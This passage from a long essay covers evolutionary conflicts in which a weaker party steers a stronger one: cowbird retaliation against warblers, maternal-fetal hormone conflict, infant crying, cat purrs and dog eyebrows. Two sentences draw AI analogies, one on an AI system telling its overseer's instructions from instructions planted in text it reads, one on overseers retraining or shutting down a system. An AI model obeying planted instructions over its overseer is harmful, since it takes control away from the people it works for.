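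### Parasites that punish rejection

A host that recognises a foreign egg may still be better off keeping it if the parasite can retaliate. Zahavi, who also suggested that chicks blackmail their parents, proposed in 1979 that adult cuckoos might destroy the broods of hosts that reject their eggs. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis.

In a study published in 2007, Jeffrey Hoover and Scott Robinson tested whether cowbirds retaliate against prothonotary warblers that reject their eggs. They removed cowbird eggs from some warbler nests, as if the warblers had rejected them, and left the eggs in others. The nests without cowbird eggs were destroyed far more often. But they were safe if the researchers had made the entrance too small for a cowbird, which suggests that cowbirds were destroying the nests.

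Whether the threat works depends on how many of its own young a host can save by giving in. Suppose a warbler raises two of its own young alongside a cowbird, or four if it throws the cowbird egg out and there is no retaliation. If retaliation destroys the whole brood, throwing the egg out leaves the warbler with more young on average only if the chance of retaliation is below one half. A reed warbler that raises a common cuckoo chick raises none of its own young, so it has nothing to lose by rejecting the egg. Davies therefore doubts that the hypothesis can apply to parasites that clear the nest. He cites evidence for the hypothesis from magpies, which can raise some of their own young alongside those of the great spotted cuckoo.

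Bergstrom and Bergstrom's lamb could threaten its mother only with its own death. A warbler loses nothing if a cowbird chick dies, but the adult cowbird can threaten the warbler's young. An outsider can therefore steer a receiver that recognises it and has no stake in its welfare.

A warbler that loses its brood often nests again, giving the cowbird another chance to lay. That benefit could explain why cowbirds destroy nests even if no warbler ever changed its behaviour in response, so the destruction need not have evolved as a punishment. Consistent with this, Hoover and Robinson found that cowbirds also destroyed some nests in which they had never laid. Later work by Hoover and his colleagues, announced by the University of Illinois, found that cowbirds adjust their use of a host to how well their young have done there, so they do seem to keep track of results.

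### What mistaken rejection costs

To respond only to its own young, a parent needs a mark that they have and outsiders can't copy in time. It also has to know that mark before an outsider can teach it the wrong one. An AI system would need something similar to tell its overseer's instructions from ones that outsiders have planted in the text it reads. Even with a fairly good mark, a parent will sometimes reject its own egg or chick, and if outsiders are rare enough, these mistakes can do more harm than the outsiders do.

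Davies and his colleagues calculated this balance for reed warblers faced with cuckoo eggs that resemble the warblers' own. When warblers try to reject such an egg, they pick the wrong one about 30 per cent of the time. Even when they pick the right one, they break half an egg of their own on average. The table shows how many warbler eggs survive under each policy.

| Policy | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
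|---|---|---|
| Accept all eggs | 4 | 0 |
| Try to reject a cuckoo egg | 3.6 | 1.75 |

A warbler that tries to reject a cuckoo egg saves an average of 1.75 eggs if its nest contains one and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only if cuckoos lay in more than about 19 per cent of nests. Across Britain they laid in about 6 per cent, so most warblers did better to accept the eggs in their nests. In experiments, warblers accepted 97 per cent of the model eggs that resembled their own.

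Better recognition would change this balance considerably. If warblers made half as many mistakes and the other figures stayed the same, they would benefit from rejection once cuckoos laid in about 8 per cent of nests.

Warblers can also limit the harm from mistakes by becoming suspicious only when the risk is high. When the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, the warblers rejected 56 per cent of the same kind of model egg. They also adjust over the years. At Wicken Fen, near Cambridge, cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of reed warbler nests in 1985 but in only 2 to 6 per cent by 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected model eggs unlike their own fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies and his colleagues calculated that this decline was too fast for genetic change, so the warblers were probably responding to how many cuckoos were around.

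## Pregnancy: when the weaker party acts on the stronger one's body directly

A fetus can change how its mother's body works without first getting her to respond to a display. The placenta, which grows from the embryo and carries its genes, widens her arteries, takes nutrients from her blood and releases hormones into it. A reed warbler could ignore a cuckoo chick's calls and lose nothing by it, but a pregnant woman can't ignore her fetus in the same way.

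In *Genetic Conflicts in Human Pregnancy* (1993), the evolutionary biologist David Haig built a theory of pregnancy on the fetus's direct access to its mother's body. He applied Trivers's reasoning to pregnancy, which most researchers had viewed as cooperation between mother and fetus. Selection favours fetal genes that draw more nutrients than is best for the mother to give, and maternal genes that limit the transfer and save something for later children. Mother and fetus both gain if a healthy baby is born, so the conflict is over how much the mother provides and, in the first weeks, whether the pregnancy continues.

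### Arteries that cannot close

Early in pregnancy, cells from the placenta invade the wall of the womb and remodel the small arteries there into wide vessels that can't constrict. According to Haig, this has three consequences. The mother can't make the blood reaching the placenta less nutritious without also depriving her own tissues. She loses most of her control over how much blood flows there. And the placenta can release hormones straight into her bloodstream, which carries them to organs far from the womb.

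This arrangement is dangerous for the mother because these arteries can't close on their own after the birth, so the muscle of the womb has to contract and squeeze them shut to stop the bleeding. A large brain doesn't seem to require an invasive placenta, since dolphins also bear large-brained young, but their placentas come away without leaving a wound because they don't invade the mother's tissue. Haig regards heavy bleeding after birth as collateral damage from the conflict.

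### The hormone that sustains a pregnancy

In the first weeks, the mother's body can end the pregnancy. The lining of the womb depends on progesterone, which comes from the corpus luteum, the remains of the follicle that released the egg. Luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland keeps the corpus luteum working, but about two weeks after ovulation LH is no longer enough. The lining then breaks down, and any embryo is lost. An embryo prevents this by making human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), which resembles LH and also keeps the corpus luteum working. By about the seventh week, the placenta makes enough progesterone itself.

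McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, suggest that hCG began as a forgery of the mother's own signal, which let an embryo survive whatever its quality. Mothers then evolved to require more of the hormone. A defective embryo has trouble making large amounts of a complex protein, so the amount of hCG became a test of the embryo's health.

Embryos have since evolved ways to pass the test without being any healthier. Each set of human chromosomes has six copies of the gene for the part of hCG that distinguishes it from LH. hCG also has a half-life in the blood of at least 11 hours, compared with 21 to 25 minutes for LH. If both hormones were produced at the same rate, that difference alone would make the level of hCG nearly thirty times that of LH.

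Keegan and Patten (2022), in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve testing embryos. The genes for LH and hCG lie side by side, so a mother tends to pass them on together. Suppose a variant of this pair lowers a mother's LH and raises hCG in the embryos that inherit it. Embryos without the variant miscarry, and later pregnancies replace some of them. If an ordinary mother has four children, a given copy of one of her genes reaches two of them on average. A mother with the variant might have only three, but all three carry it. The variant spreads although it leaves mothers with fewer children and makes no embryo healthier. In their model, a rare variant that always kills embryos without it can spread as long as it reduces the mother's number of children by less than half.

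The two explanations are compatible, and neither has direct proof, but some evidence suggests that the womb can detect an embryo's quality. In the 2025 study *Stalling of the endometrial decidual reaction determines the recurrence risk of miscarriage*, researchers exposed samples of womb lining to fluid in which IVF embryos had grown. Fluid from 40 embryos that later failed to implant suppressed several of the genes that prepare the lining for pregnancy.

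### Large doses, small effects

Insulin lowers blood sugar by making the body's tissues absorb sugar. Haig proposed in 1993 that another hormone, human placental lactogen (hPL), makes the mother's tissues respond less to insulin. Sugar then stays in her blood for longer after a meal, and more of it reaches the fetus. The mother's body responds by making more insulin.

Such a contest should escalate over many generations, because selection favours fetuses that release more hormone and mothers who are less sensitive to it. If output doubles ten times and sensitivity halves each time, the placenta releases about a thousand times as much hormone for the same effect.

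Most hormones work in tiny quantities, but the placenta releases about a gram of hPL a day, with fairly minor effects. In the Edge interview *Genomic Imprinting* (2002), Haig called such large quantities the best evidence of conflict between mother and fetus. He compared placental hormones to junk mail, which is cheap to send and seldom persuades anyone, and contrasted them with a whisper between two people who want the same thing.

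Haig (2008) notes in *Placental Growth Hormone-Related Proteins and Prolactin-Related Proteins* that when a fetus lacks the genes for hPL, there is little effect if the mother is well nourished. That fits the idea that mothers have become insensitive to the hormone. It fits less well with another image of the theory, which The New York Times (2006) described as a tug of war in which both sides pull hard and the flag barely moves. In a tug of war like that, the flag should move a long way if one side lets go.

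Haig answers that a mother's body can adjust when the hormone is missing, because a healthy baby is in her interest too. The hormone may matter only when she is short of food or otherwise under stress and her interests and the baby's diverge further. An experiment on mice makes this plausible. Mothers and litters without one placental hormone did well in ordinary conditions, but the litters aborted when researchers kept the mothers in thin air. Litters with the hormone survived the same treatment.

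Haig first thought that hPL activates the mother's receptors for prolactin, a hormone she makes herself. In that case she should have evolved to make less prolactin during pregnancy, but she makes more. He now thinks that one of the two hormones may block the receptor. Placental growth hormone fits his theory better, because the mother's pituitary almost stops making its own growth hormone as the placental supply rises.

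Stadtmauer, Basanta and colleagues (2025), in *Cell type and cell signalling innovations underlying mammalian pregnancy*, looked for escalation more broadly. They compared gene activity in placental and maternal cells from six mammals, including opossums, mice and humans. If Haig is right, mothers should have fewer receptors for a signal in species whose placentas make more of it. Only a few signal-receptor pairs followed this pattern, and even the clearest, involving the growth factor IGF2, was at best marginally significant. The prolactin receptors, which hPL also binds, became more active in mothers as the genes for hPL multiplied, the reverse of what escalation predicts.

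With only six species, the test could easily miss a real pattern. Gene activity also doesn't reveal changes such as hCG lasting longer in the blood. The team did find support for a related prediction, that mother and placenta should seldom make the same signal, because the mother's body could then respond to the placenta's output as if it were her own. GDF15, a hormone linked to nausea in pregnancy, may be another case of escalation. The activity of its gene seems to have risen more than a hundredfold in the lineage of Old World monkeys, apes and humans, according to *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness*, a 2025 review. Escalation has probably happened with some hormones, but it doesn't seem to be the general rule.

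### Genes marked by the parent they came from

The father's genes also affect the conflict. As with the two lambs, a gene from the father is less likely than one from the mother to be in her next child, unless couples always stay together. Selection should therefore favour genes that make the fetus demand more from the mother when they come from the father.

Genes can differ in this way because of genomic imprinting. Egg and sperm cells put chemical marks on some genes that make each gene's activity in the offspring depend on which parent the gene came from. Moore and Haig (1991) proposed in *Genomic imprinting in mammalian development* that imprinting evolved because maternal and paternal genes have conflicting interests in how much a mother gives her young.

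Two mouse genes are the standard example. *Igf2*, active when it comes from the father, makes the growth factor IGF2. *Igf2r*, active when it comes from the mother, makes a receptor that captures IGF2 without passing on its signal. Disabling *Igf2* stunts the placenta and fetus, and disabling *Igf2r* makes them grow larger (Keverne 2001). In experiments in the early 1990s, pups without a working paternal *Igf2* weighed about 60 per cent of normal at birth, while those without a working maternal *Igf2r* weighed roughly 30 per cent more than normal.

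Crosses between species test the theory more directly, because the conflict should be stronger where females have more partners. In the Edge interview, Haig described how Paul Vrana crossed a largely monogamous mouse species with one whose litters often have several fathers. The young were unusually large when the father came from the less monogamous species and unusually small when the mother did. Vrana traced most of the difference to imprinted genes.

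Conflict theory explains *Igf2* and the mouse crosses well, but it may not explain every imprinted gene. *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* (Wilkins, 2014) discusses a rival theory, that the father's copy of a gene may be silent because the mother's copy works better with her body. The effects of *Grb10* on growth are consistent with this theory. A 2026 study of rats, *Fundamental and unique roles of PLAC1 in the regulation of rat and human trophoblast cell development*, reports that the mother's copy of *PLAC1* limits the growth of the tissue that makes placental hormones, as conflict theory predicts, but also promotes the placenta's invasion of the womb, which the theory doesn't predict.

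### Diabetes and high blood pressure

Haig attributed two common illnesses of pregnancy to the conflict. The first is gestational diabetes, in which a woman's blood sugar rises too high. In his account, this happens when she can't make enough insulin to counter the placental hormones.

In *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism is a critical function of the imprinted Igf2 gene*, Lopez-Tello, Yong and colleagues (2023) showed that a placenta can have this kind of influence. They bred mice whose litters lacked *Igf2* only in the hormone-producing cells of the placenta. The placentas grew to a normal size, but the mothers responded to insulin as strongly as if they weren't pregnant. The fetuses had 33 per cent less sugar in their blood and weighed 9 per cent less. The mothers had normal levels of IGF2 in their blood, so other hormones must have carried the effect. In humans, two studies have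 linked a mother's blood sugar to *IGF2* variants that her fetus inherited from its father, which also points to the fetus as the source.

There is good evidence that the fetus changes its mother's metabolism, but it is less clear that the change goes beyond what is best for her. The mothers in the experiment also did not grow the extra insulin-producing tissue that mice normally grow in pregnancy, and they had less prolactin, which promotes its growth. The placenta may therefore help trigger the response that Haig described as the mother's defence, which would look more like coordination than conflict.

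Pre-eclampsia is a weaker case. This illness usually develops late in pregnancy and combines high blood pressure with damage to organs such as the liver and kidneys. Haig suggested that it begins with a poorly nourished fetus. The placenta releases substances that constrict blood vessels elsewhere in the mother's body, so more blood flows through the placental arteries, which can't constrict. High doses of one such substance, soluble FLT1, damage her blood vessels.

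*Pre-eclampsia and maternal–fetal conflict* (2018) points out that pre-eclampsia is common only in humans, who have the most invasive placentas. But the theory works only if raising the mother's blood pressure sometimes benefits the fetus. Hollegaard, Byars and colleagues (2013), in *Parent-Offspring Conflict and the Persistence of Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension in Modern Humans*, looked for such a benefit in more than 750,000 Danish births. Children whose mothers had high blood pressure in the first three months of pregnancy had lower rates of 12 of 14 groups of diseases. High blood pressure in the last three months doubled the risk of death in infancy, and pre-eclampsia raised the risk of all 14 groups.

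The apparent benefit rests on only 678 early cases, and two of the 12 reductions were statistically significant. None of these 678 infants died in their first year, but at the overall death rate in the data, we would expect only about one death. Doctors also usually classify high blood pressure found this early as a condition the woman already had, in which case the fetus didn't cause it.

*Assessing the impact of maternal blood pressure during pregnancy on perinatal health* (2026) used inherited differences in blood pressure as a natural experiment. For every 10 mmHg that a woman's genes added to her systolic pressure, the odds of a low-birth-weight baby rose by 33 per cent and the odds of a high-birth-weight baby fell by 24 per cent. This is evidence against the simple idea that higher pressure feeds the fetus better. It doesn't quite rule out Haig's mechanism, in which the mother's blood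 vessels narrow everywhere except where they supply the placenta.

### Is any of this signalling?

Haig (2014), in *Troubled sleep*, argues that pregnancy goes wrong so often because mother and offspring can't send each other reliable signals. The cells of a heart or kidney have the same genes, so selection favours accurate communication among them. Mother and offspring differ genetically, so selection favours one side exaggerating its signals and the other discounting them.

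This is too strong as a general claim. Models of begging show that signals can be honest despite a conflict of interest, and the womb lining does seem to respond to differences between healthy and failing embryos. But that response concerns quality, and a mother also needs to know how much a healthy fetus requires. Haig has a better case on need, noting that the placenta releases its hormones at a nearly constant rate over hours and even days. Unlike a nestling's begging, which gets stronger with hunger, a steady flow of hormone can't show what the fetus needs that day.

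Haig also accepts that the conflict is often mild. He writes that when food is plentiful, it may be "no more than a petty squabble" over sugar and fat. Stadtmauer and colleagues likewise describe the history of these signals as a mix of conflict, cooperation and constraint.

The hormones are signals in Maynard Smith and Harper's sense, because the mother's response to them also evolved. A widened artery isn't a signal, because it lets more blood through whether or not anything in the mother responds.

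Even the hormones are harder to refuse than begging. Great tits can start giving less weight to begging within a week if food is short, but a pregnant woman can't decide to disregard a hormone. Her body can counter it with insulin, though lower sensitivity to it takes many generations to evolve.

An overseer who retrains an AI system or cuts off its power acts on it directly, as the placenta acts on the mother, while an instruction has an effect only if the system follows it.

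A baby loses direct access to its mother's body at birth. It can no longer raise her blood sugar or widen her arteries, and it gets milk only if she responds to its crying.

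## Human infants: what crying can and cannot make a parent do

Mothers in very different societies respond to crying promptly and in much the same way. Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017), in *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries, including Kenya, Japan and Argentina, and tested which of five responses became more likely when a baby made sounds of distress. Mothers tended to pick the baby up and talk to it. They were unlikely to kiss it, distract it, or see to a practical need by feeding, burping or changing it. They may do those things later, but their first reaction is to go to the baby, whatever is wrong.

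When 43 American mothers heard their own babies cry, brain scans showed increased activity in areas that process sound and in areas that prepare movement and speech. Scans of 44 Chinese mothers showed a similar response to crying, but also to recordings of babies laughing and babbling and of a woman crying. So the brain's readiness to act isn't specific to infant crying, and a scan can't show that a mother has to act on it.

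People without children also respond to crying. *Fathers today* summarises a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 350 participants, in which crying activated largely the same brain network in parents and non-parents, though parents' hearing areas responded more strongly. Such comparisons can't show whether the difference comes from hormones, birth or months of practice. Experiments on mice can separate these causes better.

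### How a mouse learns to answer pup calls

A mouse pup that has strayed from the nest makes ultrasonic calls, and its mother follows them and carries it back. Most females that have never had young ignore the calls at first. *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition* (Marlin, Mitre and colleagues, 2015) tested whether oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in childbirth and milk release, changes this. The researchers gave virgin females either oxytocin or salt water and recorded how many began to retrieve pups.

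| Conditions | With oxytocin | With salt water |
|---|---|---|
| Injected, living with a mother and her litter, tested within 12 hours | 20 of 36 | 6 of 27 |
| Injected, living alone, tested over six days | 9 of 19 | 2 of 16 |
| Infused into the left auditory cortex, living with a mother and her litter, tested within 12 hours | 12 of 16 | 3 of 11 |

The last row suggests that the hormone acts in the left auditory cortex. When the researchers temporarily silenced it in experienced females, retrieval fell from 97 to 49 per cent. Silencing the right side had no clear effect, though they tried this on only five animals.

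Neurons in this area receive both excitatory and inhibitory inputs. Recordings from single neurons showed that in inexperienced females, the two were poorly matched when a pup called, and the neuron seldom fired reliably. In mothers and experienced virgins, inhibition rose and fell along with excitation, so the neuron fired at the same points each time the call was played. Responses to plain tones did not differ between the groups. When the researchers played calls to inexperienced females while supplying oxytocin, the neurons shifted towards the mothers' pattern over the following hours.

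Oxytocin seems to matter mainly for learning. Experienced females still retrieved pups when the researchers blocked its receptors in the left auditory cortex. With one of the two drugs, their success rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The drop was not statistically significant, but a test on only eight mice could have missed a modest effect.

Virgins can start retrieving pups without giving birth or receiving extra oxytocin. Those injected with only salt water generally did so after at least two days with a mother and her litter. According to the review *From Parental Behavior to Sexual Function*, virgins housed with an experienced mother responded to pup calls about 50 per cent sooner than those housed with pups alone, so they seem to learn partly from her example.

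Mothers may still differ from other experienced females. In *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, McRae, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) let mice choose between a speaker playing pup calls and one playing white noise, with no pups or nest smells nearby. Mothers preferred the calls for the first two minutes. Virgins that had learned to retrieve pups as well as the mothers did showed no preference. McRae and colleagues treat this as a difference between innate and learned maternal behaviour, but the mothers had each raised two litters, while the virgins had spent only three to six days with one. The mothers' longer experience with pups could explain the result just as well as their having given birth.

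*Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* cites evidence that pup calls can set off lasting activity in the neurons that release oxytocin. A call may therefore both prompt a mother to act and help her brain learn to respond to later calls.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to people. In *Effects of oxytocin administration and conditioned oxytocin on brain activity*, 78 volunteers had their brains scanned while they listened to babies crying, and those who had received oxytocin responded no differently from those given a placebo. However, giving a single dose to adults who have already heard many babies cry is a poor test of whether oxytocin helps new parents learn.

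### Can parents tell what a cry means?

Many parents believe they can hear whether a baby is hungry or lonely, and there are phone apps meant to translate cries. *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* (Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 39,201 cries from 24 French babies. The researchers left recorders in the babies' rooms for 48 hours at a time, at up to four ages between 15 days and three and a half months. Parents noted what they thought was wrong and what stopped the crying. The researchers then labelled each cry as hunger, discomfort or isolation, based on what had stopped it.

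A computer program trained on ten features of the sound of babies' cries, such as pitch and roughness, identified the cause of a cry 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Training and testing it on different cries by the same baby raised this only to 38 per cent, with wide uncertainty. Adult listeners scored about 35 per cent, whether they had first rated a baby's cries to get used to them (146 people) or practised with feedback on every answer (102 people). Parents were no more accurate than people without children.

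The same cries did reveal who was crying. The program picked the right baby out of 24 in 28 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent by chance.

These results probably understate what parents can hear at home. The cries lasted less than a second on average, so any information in the rhythm of a longer bout was lost. Some cries may also have been mislabelled, because picking up a hungry baby can quieten it for a while, and such errors would hide a real difference. The researchers left out pain cries, which do sound different. According to *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, pain makes the voice so unstable that it is harder to tell which baby is crying.

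Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues conclude that crying is probably a graded signal of distress. Parents can learn from it how upset the baby is, but not why. They have to work out the reason from other clues, such as when the baby last ate, and they seem to do this fairly well. In 75 per cent of cases, the cause parents named matched the action that stopped the crying. Their true accuracy may be lower, because a parent who suspects hunger will try milk first, and milk can also soothe a baby that was only lonely.

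A parent can tell that a remedy has worked when the crying stops. Suppose that the three causes are equally likely and that only the right remedy works. A parent who tries the remedies in random order will need two attempts on average, and never more than three, even if the cry gives no clue to its cause. A vague signal can therefore still get a baby what it needs if the parent is willing to keep trying.

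### Need, vigour or excessive demand

Babies often cry when nothing seems to be wrong. Crying peaks at around six to eight weeks, and some healthy babies cry inconsolably for hours, a condition called colic. In 1998 the Finnish biologist Virpi Lummaa and her colleagues discussed several evolutionary explanations for intense crying, and the American researcher Joseph Soltis reviewed the evidence in 2004.

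One explanation is that crying honestly signals need, as in Godfray's model of begging. This fits ordinary crying, which usually stops when someone feeds or holds the baby, but it fits colic badly, because nothing the parent provides ends the crying.

Colic might instead signal vigour. Zimmer (2004), in *My Darwinian Daughters*, describes the idea that a baby that cries hard shows it is strong enough to be worth raising, because crying uses energy, perhaps enough to double a baby's metabolic rate. If so, parents should give more to babies that cry loudly because those babies are likely to survive, much as some birds favour healthy chicks when food is short. Cries do contain some information about health. *Defining and distinguishing infant behavioral states using acoustic cry analysis* reports that in 27 earlier studies, computers distinguished the cries of babies with conditions such as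 brain damage with an average accuracy of 97 per cent. This shows that some serious illnesses change the voice, but not that parents give more care to healthy babies that cry for longer.

The third explanation is that babies demand more than they need, as Trivers's theory predicts. Zimmer notes that monkey mothers come to ignore many of their infants' distress calls, which are often false alarms. That would limit what an infant can gain by exaggerating.

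Soltis thought that the evidence on excessive crying fitted the vigour explanation best but did not strongly support any of the three. The explanations are hard to separate because they all predict that crying brings care. They differ in which babies they predict will cry most, but to test this, researchers would need to measure a baby's health and needs independently of its crying.

The best-known evidence that crying can save a baby's life comes from the Maasai, cattle herders in Kenya and Tanzania. During a severe drought, the psychiatrist Marten deVries rated the temperament of Maasai infants and picked out the ten easiest and the ten most difficult. The "difficult" label covers frequent, intense crying and irregular habits. When deVries returned, he could trace only 13 of the 20 families. Five of the seven easy babies had died, but only one of the six difficult ones.

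The 1984 report is often cited as proof that demanding babies get fed. Bornstein and colleagues also state that crying infants receive better care in famines. But if temperament made no difference to survival, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in ten samples of this size. The missing families could also have changed the result. Even if the difference is real, the study can't show whether the difficult babies survived because their demands got them fed, because they were stronger to begin with, or because Maasai parents valued a forceful child.

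### Waking at night to delay a sibling

Haig has argued that night waking is partly an excessive demand. Frequent suckling, especially at night, delays the return of a mother's fertility. In 2014 he revived a proposal by Nicholas Blurton Jones and a co-author that babies evolved to wake and nurse at night because this postponed the birth of a sibling who would compete with them.

Delaying the mother's next birth could greatly improve a baby's chance of survival. In rural Senegal, 16 per cent of children died in their second year if their mother gave birth again during that year, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. If the new birth caused the whole difference, delaying it would raise a child's chance of survival by 0.12. The mother would then have more surviving children overall if the delay reduced her number of surviving later children by less than 0.12 on average. Her baby counts a full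 sibling's survival as half its own, so it would benefit if the reduction was less than 0.24. A delay that led to 0.2 fewer surviving later children would therefore benefit the baby but lower the mother's total. The real effect on survival is probably smaller than 0.12, because poverty or illness could cause both short gaps between births and early deaths.

Haig points out that babies' sleep becomes more broken after six months, around the time many breastfeeding mothers would begin to regain fertility. He also cites two rare disorders involving the same group of imprinted genes. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack the father's copy, cry weakly, suck feebly and sleep a lot. Babies with Angelman syndrome, who lack the mother's copy, wake often. The father's genes thus seem to promote waking, as the conflict theory of imprinting predicts.

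The anthropologist James McKenna, who has filmed and monitored sleeping mothers and babies, replied that babies wake for many reasons. *Night waking among breastfeeding mothers and infants* (McKenna, 2014) reports that 40 per cent of babies' arousals came within about two seconds of the mother's own. Some of these led to feeds that might not have happened if she had slept on. Waking may also protect babies, because a baby in light sleep rouses more easily if its breathing stops. McKenna doubts that anyone can infer the normal function of genes from disorders as severe and variable as these two.

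He also suggested that Western expectations make infant sleep seem more of a struggle than it is elsewhere. Haig answered with a survey in which parents in ten countries said whether their child had a sleep problem. The share who reported one was 10 per cent in Vietnam, 76 per cent in China, and between 23 and 32 per cent in the five Western countries.

The two disagree less than this exchange suggests. McKenna accepts that a baby would gain from delaying a sibling, and Haig accepts that night feeds also provide food. The effect on birth spacing is untested, and *Postpartum depression and mother–offspring conflict over maternal investment* (2021) still listed it as a question for future research.

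If Haig is right, night nursing gives a baby back some of the direct influence on its mother's body that it lost at birth. But suckling can suppress ovulation only if she lets the baby nurse. Breastfed babies whose mothers don't feed them at night sleep longer, even though they drink the same milk by day. Distance also weakens the signal. McKenna found that night feeds could drop by 50 to 70 per cent when a baby slept about three metres away instead of in its mother's bed.

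### When crying drives care away

A crying baby can make its own position worse, whereas a begging chick that gets no response loses only the effort. The 2021 study linked babies' night waking to symptoms of depression in mothers, apparently because the mothers lost sleep too. It couldn't establish which caused which, and a depressed mother may also notice or remember more waking.

Crying distresses parents most when it seems excessive or they can't soothe it, according to *Music training and empathy positively impact adults' sensitivity to infant distress*. A few parents become violent, and louder or longer crying then brings the baby harm instead of help. In a Dutch survey of more than 3,000 parents that Sijmen Reijneveld and colleagues published in 2004, 5.6 per cent of those with six-month-old babies said they had slapped, shaken or smothered the baby at least once because of its crying.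 The true share may be higher, since parents have reason to hide what they did.

Other parents respond too little. *Limbic-visual attenuation to crying faces underlies neglectful mothering* found that in neglectful mothers, brain areas that process faces and emotion responded less to pictures of crying babies than they did in a control group. The study didn't use the sound of crying, and it can't show whether a weak response causes neglect or results from it. Still, it suggests that the response Bornstein and colleagues found in many countries varies in strength between parents.

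A parent can also withdraw care completely. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reviewed descriptions of 60 societies to find out when parents killed newborn babies. The reasons fell mostly into three groups: the father was not the mother's partner, the baby was deformed or very ill, or the mother lacked the means to raise it, for instance because she had twins or no one to help her. These accounts record what people told anthropologists, so they are better evidence of why parents killed newborns than of how often. A baby can't change any of these circumstances by crying, and Soltis suggested that a very sick baby's abnormal cry may even contribute to the decision to withdraw care.

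In some periods, parents abandoned babies far more often than most people now imagine. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy reports in *Mother Nature* (1999) that of some 15,000 babies left at a foundling home in Florence between 1755 and 1773, two thirds died before their first birthday. The deaths were due to conditions in the home as well as to the parents' choice, and many parents may have hoped that their baby would do better there.

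Hrdy also describes a policy in nineteenth-century Paris that required poor mothers to stay with their newborns and nurse them for eight days. The share who then abandoned their babies fell from 24 to 10 per cent. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the mothers may have benefited from the food and rest. But the drop fits the mouse experiments, in which females began responding to pups after living with them.

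Hinton's example of a baby controlling its mother therefore describes a mother who has already stayed with her baby. The baby can bring her to it many times a night by crying, but she has to work out what it wants, and it cannot make her come if she stops responding.

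## Cats and dogs: steering a more intelligent species without kinship

Pets are the closest real example of a less intelligent animal steering an unrelated, more intelligent one. A cat relies on its owner for food, and the owner feeds it knowing that it isn't a relative. A cuckoo chick, by contrast, deceives a reed warbler into feeding it as if it were the warbler's own young.

### The cry in a cat's purr

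Some cats ask for food with a purr that their owners find hard to ignore. McComb, Taylor and colleagues investigated why in *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009). According to National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr*, the idea came from McComb's own cat, Pepo, which regularly woke her by purring.

Cats tend to go quiet around strangers, so the researchers trained owners to make the recordings at home. They collected purrs from ten cats, some made while the cat was seeking food and others while it was resting or being stroked. They set all the recordings to the same volume and played them to 50 people. Listeners, even those who had never owned a cat, judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant. Cat owners were slightly better at telling the two kinds apart.

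An ordinary purr is a low rumble. The food-seeking purrs also contained a higher sound, like a cry or a meow, at an average of about 380 hertz, which is close to the pitch of a crying baby. The stronger this sound was, the more urgent the purr seemed. When the researchers removed it from the recordings and changed nothing else, listeners found the purrs less urgent. *A cat’s “solicitation purr” contains a cry* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, points out that listeners didn't find them more pleasant.

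McComb and her colleagues suggest that the purr exploits a sensitivity to infants' cries that people share with other mammals. The similar pitch of the purr and the cry makes this plausible, but it isn't direct evidence for it. The study also doesn't show whether a more urgent purr gets a cat fed sooner, because the listeners only rated recordings.

Cats may learn this purr instead of inheriting it. In the University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation*, McComb says that the purr mostly develops in cats that live one-to-one with an owner, while cats in busy households more often meow. McComb suspects that ordinary purrs contain a faint version of the cry and that cats learn to exaggerate it. If so, owners also train their cats, which keep using the purrs that get a response.

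People can't tell much about what a cat wants from its meows. In *Classification of domestic cat (Felis catus) vocalizations* (2003), listeners tried to match meows from 12 cats to five situations and did only modestly better than chance. They did better with a series of meows than with a single one. An owner has to work out the rest from the circumstances, such as an empty bowl, as a parent does with a baby's cry.

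The Irish Examiner's *Meowing a tool cats use to control their keepers* describes a study that compared domestic cats with five wild species, including the African wildcat. The domestic cats' meows varied more, which the researchers attribute to domestication. But the same pattern could arise if each cat learned which meows worked in its own home.

### A dog's raised eyebrows

Dogs can raise the inner ends of their eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and more like a baby's. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, tested whether this helps dogs get adopted. They filmed 29 dogs at four English shelters for two minutes each while a stranger stood in front of the kennel, then recorded how long each dog waited for adoption. They left out two dogs with unusually long stays.

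Among the other 27 dogs, those that raised their eyebrows more were adopted sooner. The fitted curve predicts a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raised its eyebrows five times in the two minutes, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer.

The result could be a fluke, because the researchers tested 12 possible predictors. A link at least as strong as the one with eyebrow-raising would arise by chance about eight times in a thousand (*p* = 0.008). With 12 predictors, a standard correction requires *p* to be below about 0.004, and Waller and her colleagues acknowledge that none of their results would pass. The study also can't show that adopters were responding to the eyebrows, since dogs that often raise them may differ in other ways that people like.

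Even if the effect is real, it doesn't steer adopters toward the dogs that most need homes, since there is no evidence that those dogs raise their eyebrows more. It may not increase the number of adoptions either. If ten visitors each adopt one of twelve dogs, two dogs will be left, though the dogs' eyebrows may affect which two.

Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* that people had shaped this ability by favouring dogs that made the movement. They dissected the faces of six dogs and four grey wolves. The dogs generally had a distinct muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, while the wolves had only a few fibres or a tendon in its place. The paper is inconsistent about which muscle one dog, a Siberian husky, lacked. A table lists the eyebrow muscle as missing, but the text describes the missing muscle as the one that pulls back the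 outer corner of the eye.

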